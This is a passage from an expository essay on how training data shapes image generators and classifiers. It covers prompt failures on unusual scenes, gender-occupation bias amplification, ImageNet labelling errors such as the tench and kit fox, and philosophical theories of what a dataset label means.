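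All the models did worse on the unusual versions. SANA 1.5, one of the weaker models, scored 0.82 on the ordinary version, 0.35 when the prompt described the unusual result and 0.23 when it didn't. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because an unusual picture automatically got zero if the model had failed the ordinary version of the same scenario. Another model, BAGEL, did better on prompts that didn't describe the result if it reasoned in text first. That comparison is fairly clean, but it mainly shows that reasoning helps a model work out what to draw, and a request for a full wine glass already describes the result.

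Lei and colleagues also replaced common nouns with descriptions of the same thing, and scores on the unusual pictures improved. A familiar noun in a prompt may therefore act much like a category label and produce its usual picture, as "vector art" produced the iStock watermark in Stable Diffusion. One could try replacing "wine glass" with "a bowl of thin glass on a stem".

Newer models aren't always better. In Cazzaniga's test where the prompt didn't specify a time, the oldest GPT image model drew 9 of 9 clocks at 10:10 and GPT 1.5 drew none. In the Flux family, the share rose from 3 of 9 for Flux.1 to 27 of 27 for Flux.3. Neither change seems to have a published explanation.

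### Engineers, mechanics and the choice of baseline

Prompts also make bias amplification harder to measure, because people write them differently from the training captions. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* examines how this mismatch affects a comparison of gender and occupation.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar generated portraits for 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation they drew 500 training pictures whose captions mentioned it. An automatic classifier then estimated the percentage of women among the generated faces, G, and the training faces, T. Their measure of amplification is

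|G − 50| − |T − 50|

so it is positive if the generated images are further from an even split. In their example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones, which gives 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57.

The training captions often state the person's gender, but the prompts never do. On average, 59.5% of the captions contained a gender word, and people seem to add one more often when the gender is unusual for the job. For example, the captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

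Suppose 20 of 100 training pictures of mechanics show women. After removing the pictures whose captions mention gender, about 6 pictures of women and 56 of men remain, so women make up about 10% of the rest. A model that had learned the data perfectly would then draw women about 10% of the time for a prompt that just says "mechanic". Compared with all 100 pictures, it would seem to amplify the imbalance by 10 percentage points. For engineers, women make up 40% of the training pictures with gender words in their captions and 10% of those without, the same share as in the generated images.

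Another difference is that "president" in the training captions often means the head of a company or club, while the short prompt mostly produced heads of state. The researchers therefore also selected the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The table shows how the average changed.

| Training captions in the comparison | Prompts | Amplification (percentage points) |
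|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | Short | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | Short | 8.66 |
| Closest in wording | Short | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording, without gender words | Short | 4.35 |
| Any that mention the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Without gender words | The same captions | 2.05 |

The 0.68 is partly expected, because a caption that says "female mechanic" specifies the gender. The 2.05 is the fairer figure and is still small, which suggests that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the link between gender and occupation when the text matches its training data.

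Some amplification remains unexplained for the short prompts. When the comparison was limited to the training captions closest to the prompt and without gender words, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Wording can also reverse the gender majority, as "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The averages exclude occupations where the majority gender differed between the training and generated pictures, and some of those shifts could be large.

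The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing prompts with captions of the same kind tests whether the model has distorted what it learned. But whichever baseline is used, someone who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, although the collection as a whole has 25%. The researchers suggest that rewriting the training captions to resemble real prompts might change that.

Later results fit this account fairly well. Zhang and colleagues found only small shifts in diffusion models that took no prompts, where no such mismatch could arise. But matching prompts to captions doesn't remove the effect of guidance. Kim and colleagues found that guidance shifted the share of women in FLUX.2's occupational portraits by more, on average, than the 12.57 points that Seshadri, Singh and Elazar set out to explain.

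## What the label "tench" picks out

Whether a generator is wrong to draw an angler depends on what "tench" stands for. There are at least four candidates, the most obvious being the species *Tinca tinca*, a freshwater fish related to the carp. Since a training set contains images rather than fish, the label might instead stand for photographs of the species. It might also stand for photographs that people post under the name "tench", since search engines match pictures largely by the words around them, or for the pictures that ImageNet's workers accepted as showing a tench.

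A search for "tench" can miss photographs of the fish that were posted without a caption. It also returns photographs of US Navy submarines from a class named after the fish. A worker checking the results would reject a submarine but might well accept a carp. Generators train on the accepted pictures, while most users probably want a picture of a tench.

### Kit foxes, leaf beetles and jays

Luccioni and Rolnick also asked the experts who counted people in the fish pictures whether each picture showed the animal named in its label. The label was wrong for 12.3% of the 13,450 validation pictures of wild animals. This figure is slightly conservative, because a tie between experts counted as a correct label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 of the 269 categories at least half the pictures were mislabelled.

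In these mistakes, the picture fits the words of the label but shows the wrong animal. "Kit fox" is a species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and 92% of the pictures show young foxes of other species. "Leaf beetle" is a family of beetles, and 52% of its pictures are wrong, mostly because they show other beetles sitting on leaves. Many of those are ladybirds, which have their own category. The label "goldfinch" refers to the European bird, but 90% of the pictures are wrong, and most of the wrong ones show the American goldfinch. Because the words fit, a search engine returned the pictures and workers without special knowledge approved them. A generator trained on such pictures would produce a fox cub for "kit fox".

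Images can be labelled correctly and still be a narrow selection. Every "jay" picture shows a jay, but 62% of them show the blue jay, one of 49 species. Similarly, the pictures of anglers holding a tench are labelled correctly.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) extended the check to all 50,000 validation pictures. The seven annotators weren't specialists, but they had training, reference photographs and suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. In their view, 8.3% of the pictures needed a different ImageNet label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

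One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses identical twins to make the same point, that a photograph's origin can settle what it shows when its appearance can't. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her sister Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. A generator draws a tench without photographing a fish, so one can ask only what the picture resembles and which photographs the generator trained on.

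### Pictures with several objects

Even when the labelled object is present, it may be one of several. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one category in 33.3% of the pictures, while earlier audits had put the share between 11% and 21.6%. Part of the difference comes from how thoroughly annotators search. The annotators at first marked every object, including those a few dozen pixels wide that they could identify only from context, but later marked only objects that stood out on first viewing. The original label is the only valid one for 57% of the pictures.

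For the rest, the search query typically determines which object gives the picture its label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an extreme case from an earlier study of duplicate pictures, in which every copy within a group had a different label. The copies had the same content, so the content can't have determined their labels.

Classifiers learn to predict which of several valid labels ImageNet uses. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) considered how well a model would do if it recognised every object in a picture but had no information about how the labels were assigned, so that it had to pick a valid label at random. Of the pictures that show a desktop computer, 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, so this ideal model would give the official label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Two real classifiers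 gave it 71.1% of the time.

Classifiers must have learned which kinds of picture go under which label, because the prominence of the labelled object can't fully explain how often they give the official label. Tsipras and colleagues looked separately at pictures like those of the pickelhaube, where most annotators chose another object as the main one. Classifiers still gave the official label much more often than they would have by choosing at random among the objects.

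When Volkov and colleagues replaced the old labels with their own corrected ones, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose by 5.1 percentage points, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, rose by only 0.05. On pictures whose only valid label differs from the official one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 was much more accurate overall. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

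ImageNet also has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and Beyer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the objects in them. A class-conditional generator learns a separate distribution for each label. If its pictures for the two labels differed consistently, the cause would have to be how the photographs were collected or how the model was trained, so comparing them is a simple test for collection effects.

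These audits are less informative about the tench. Ordinary raters often can't identify species, so Beyer and colleagues counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote on animal pictures, which means they partly checked the label against itself.

### Whether labelled pictures can teach the object alone

There is an argument that, even if every label were correct, a network couldn't learn from them what a tench is. "Tench" and "tench held by an angler" describe most of the labelled pictures equally well, so the data don't establish which one the label means. If a network learns the second meaning, the data can't correct it, and more pictures of the same kind wouldn't help.

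An article in The Conversation interpreted the pictures of dumbbells with arms similarly. It compared the network to someone who believes that cherries only occur on top of ice cream sundaes, and concluded that the network can't distinguish what is essential to an object from what tends to accompany it. The pictures are poor evidence for that conclusion because the method drew whatever raised the score most, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

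One reply is that some photographs show the fish alone. If the tench is typical of its group of five fish categories, about 19 of its 50 validation pictures contain no people. Someone who insists that "tench" means a held tench has to treat those 19 as labelling mistakes. At ImageNet's overall error rate of 12%, one would expect about six mistakes. The observed split is roughly 60,000 times as probable if 38% of tench pictures have no people as it is if only the mistakes do:

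(0.38 / 0.12)¹⁹ · (0.62 / 0.88)³¹ ≈ 60,000

So the data count quite heavily against the narrow reading. The reply fails when exceptions are rarer than mistakes. With the black-footed ferrets, a learner that relied on the counts would treat the two correct pictures as the errors.

The exceptions also don't rule out the description "tench, held by an angler about 60% of the time", which fits all the pictures and is what a generator learns. The data can't show whether the 60% is a fact about tench or about the people who photograph them.

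A further reply is that hands appear under many other labels, so a network can learn them as a separate thing. This can work even if no tench ever appears without a hand. In the notation of the church edit, let a key have one number for fish and one for hand. Ten pictures of held tench, each with key (1, 1), give

C = [10 10; 10 10]

which has no inverse, so the statistics can't separate the two. Adding ten pictures of hands without fish, with key (0, 1), gives

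C = [10 10; 10 20] and C⁻¹ = (1/100) · [20 −10; −10 10]

The direction for a held tench is now C⁻¹(1, 1) = (0.1, 0), which responds to the fish but not to the hand. The other labels supplied the information needed to separate the two, which the tench pictures lacked.

This separates the fish only from things that also appear in other photographs. If anglers always laid tench on a kind of mat that appeared in no other photographs, it could not separate the mat from the fish. It also doesn't change what the generator draws for "tench", because the tench photographs still show the fish together with these other things.

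A developer of image generators might reply that the model is only meant to produce pictures like those labelled "tench", not to depict the fish itself. This seems right, but it concedes that the model has learned "tench" as a kind of picture rather than a fish, and disputes only whether this is a fault.

It also reduces the label's meaning to typical pictures, which is less than people mean by a word. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a concept can't be a typical example, because typical examples don't combine. In his pet fish example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, knowing that a typical pet is a dog and a typical fish is a trout doesn't tell anyone that a typical pet fish is a goldfish. A class-conditional generator can work with only typical pictures, since it receives one label at a time. A text-to-image model has to combine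 words, which can fail, as it did with the clocks that stayed at 10:10 when the prompt gave another time.

The argument therefore proves less about the tench than it seems to, though it holds for a feature that every training picture shares and appears nowhere else.

### Horses, and cows on dark nights

In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) discussed a closely related problem about thoughts, called the disjunction problem. It affects theories on which a mental symbol stands for whatever causes it. In an example from his later work, horses cause somebody's symbol "horse", but so does a cow on a dark night. We want to say that applying the symbol to the cow is a mistake. But if the symbol stands for whatever causes it, it seems to stand for "horse or cow on a dark night", which would make applying it to the cow correct. In Fodor's notation, if both S and T cause the symbol R, then R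 correlates better with "S or T" than with S alone.

Classifiers have the same problem. If fingertips on a greenish background raise the score for "tench", one could say that the label has come to mean "tench or fingertips". A generator makes the opposite error, narrowing "tench" to "tench and fingers". It also produces the picture from the label rather than the label from the picture, so Fodor's question applies to it only after somebody has turned it into a classifier.

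The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that the learning period settles what a symbol means. A teacher makes sure that only horses cause "horse" during training, and if anything else causes it later, that is an error. People often talk about training and test sets in the same way. Fodor objected that if a cow had turned up on a dark night during training, it would have caused the symbol too. So the learner had already acquired a link to "horse or cow", and the lack of cows merely hid this.

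One could answer that the teacher would have corrected the learner. Fodor rejected this because it explains the symbol's meaning by the teacher's intentions, and he wanted to explain meaning without presupposing it.

That restriction does not apply to a dataset label. People gave "tench" its meaning long before ImageNet, so its meaning is derived, like that of the percent sign, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses. The label's intended meaning is therefore fairly clear. The ImageNet team showed workers a definition of the fish, so a picture of an angler with no fish counts as a mistake.

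The network can learn the teacher's intentions only through corrections, and the workers made few relevant ones. They would have rejected a picture of hands without a fish, but had no reason to reject one that showed both. The images they rejected also didn't enter the training set as examples of what a tench isn't.

Fodor later proposed a solution called asymmetric dependence. Foxes sometimes cause the symbol "dog", but only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would too, but dogs could still cause it if foxes stopped, so the symbol means dog.

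BagNet, the classifier that scores small patches, seems to fail this test. It adds up its patch scores, so fingertips would still count towards "tench" if its response to scales and fins were erased. The dependence has to hold now, so it isn't enough that fingertips acquired this role only because there was a fish in the picture. They are like the bell in the encyclopedia's example of Pavlov's dog, which salivates at the bell only because food once came with it, although salivating doesn't mean food.

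On other theories, such as Robert Rupert's best test theory, the label refers to the fish. Rupert's theory holds that a symbol refers to the natural kind that triggers it most reliably per encounter. When tested on new photographs, the ordinary classifier recognised nearly every tench, whether in somebody's hands or in a net, whereas most pictures of hands presumably don't get the label "tench". *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, raises the related problem that some cats don't cause the symbol for cat. The classifier had the same problem with tench under water.

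The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* covers another family of theories, which derive the standard for error from a thing's function. Fodor himself leaned towards this view in 1984. A thermometer can misread the temperature because its function is to measure it, and a manufactured thing's function is what somebody intended it to do. An image generator's function is ambiguous. The anglers are correct if its function is to match the training photographs, but at best superfluous if its function is to draw tench.

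These are all theories about thoughts, and philosophers haven't agreed on any of them, so it would be rash to use one to conclude that a network does or doesn't mean tench by "tench". The theories are more useful for suggesting experiments, such as erasing the network's response to the fish and checking whether the fingertips still prompt the label.

### Lens flares and fingers

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, discusses features that classifiers use but people can't see, such as the ones behind adversarial examples. Researchers mostly took these features for noise until experiments showed that they help classifiers label new photographs correctly. Buckner warns against concluding from this that they are signal, because they could belong to a third category, artefacts, which can be useful for prediction without being features of the thing we want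 to track.

His simplest example is a lens flare, which carries information about where the light is, but its shape depends as much on the lens. Early image generators produced checkerboard patterns that likewise revealed where the edges of objects were. The patterns came from a step that enlarges the picture, so they are architecture artefacts in the terms used here.

Fingers on a fish don't fit this description very well, because they were in front of the camera and neither the lens nor the network added them. But Buckner also argues that what counts as an artefact depends on one's purpose. The director J. J. Abrams wanted the hundreds of lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so they weren't artefacts there. Similarly, the fingers are a nuisance to someone compiling a guide to fish but part of the subject for a fishing magazine. One therefore can't tell from the pixels alone whether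 something is a dataset artefact.

Two of the three ways Buckner suggests to identify artefacts are relevant here. One is to work out how each type arises, as researchers did for the checkerboards. The other is triangulation, trying many different methods on the same data and distrusting features that only one of them finds. The fingers pass this second test because they appeared in BagNet, BigGAN and the diffusion model DiT. But all three trained on ImageNet, so their agreement only rules out the networks as the source of the fingers. Testing whether the dataset is the source would require training on different images, such as divers' photographs.

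The remaining way is to intervene on one thing and see whether the other changes. Buckner used to get migraines with visual disturbances on a particular forest road, where sunlight flickered through the trees. The disturbances reliably indicated the forest, but treating them would not have changed the trees. The edits to DiT that changed the angler but hardly changed the fish were this kind of test.

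Buckner connects this with a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", so the observations alone can't explain why we expect green ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution has made some similarities stand out to us because noticing them was useful.

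A person who sees ten photographs of anglers holding tench immediately picks out the fish because they already know what hands are. The photographs alone don't establish which part of the image the label refers to. A network has to get similar knowledge from other labels, captions or earlier training.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases by where the feature came from and whether the training pictures ever show the feature and the object separately. The last column lists evidence that would show a model separates the two, and marks where someone has already found it.

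| Feature | Source | Apart in the training pictures? | Evidence of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms on dumbbells | Probably photographs of people exercising | Unknown, as nobody reported a check | A classifier accepts a dumbbell alone and rejects an arm alone |
| Fingers on tench | Anglers posing with their catch | Yes, and hands occur under other labels | The angler changes and the fish doesn't (examples from DiT); DiT, used as a classifier, recognises tench in nets (untested) |
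| Singers with microphones | The object is small and has typical surroundings | Probably | The generator draws a clear microphone with nobody near it |
| Women with blond hair | Few blond men among the celebrities | Yes, about 6% are men | Gender changes on its own while the hair stays blond |
| Frames around skin lesions | The instrument, which may vary by clinic | Yes, in both diagnoses | Removing the frame leaves the generated lesion unchanged |
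| Watermark text on churches | Stock photographs | Presumably in most pictures | An edit to one layer removes the text and keeps the church (found) |
| iStock mark on "vector art" | Previews from one agency | Probably | The same prompt reliably gives clean pictures when the user excludes watermarks |
| Shutterstock mark on video | Every clip comes from one agency | Never | Removing an adapter removes the mark and keeps the scene (examples from AnimateDiff) |
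| Clocks at 10:10 | Probably watch advertising | Probably, but uncounted | The hands show whatever time the prompt gives (found in a few models) |
| Wine glasses a third full | Probably the usual serving | Rarely, for wine | A brimming glass that still contains wine and not beer |
| Pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets | Wrong labels | In about 2 pictures of 50 | The generator draws the wild species for its label |

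In most rows, the training pictures probably contain enough information for a model to tell the feature from the object, but nobody has run the experiment. The Shutterstock mark and the ferrets are exceptions because correcting them requires help from outside the dataset. The mark requires clean footage, and the ferrets require somebody who can recognise a black-footed ferret.
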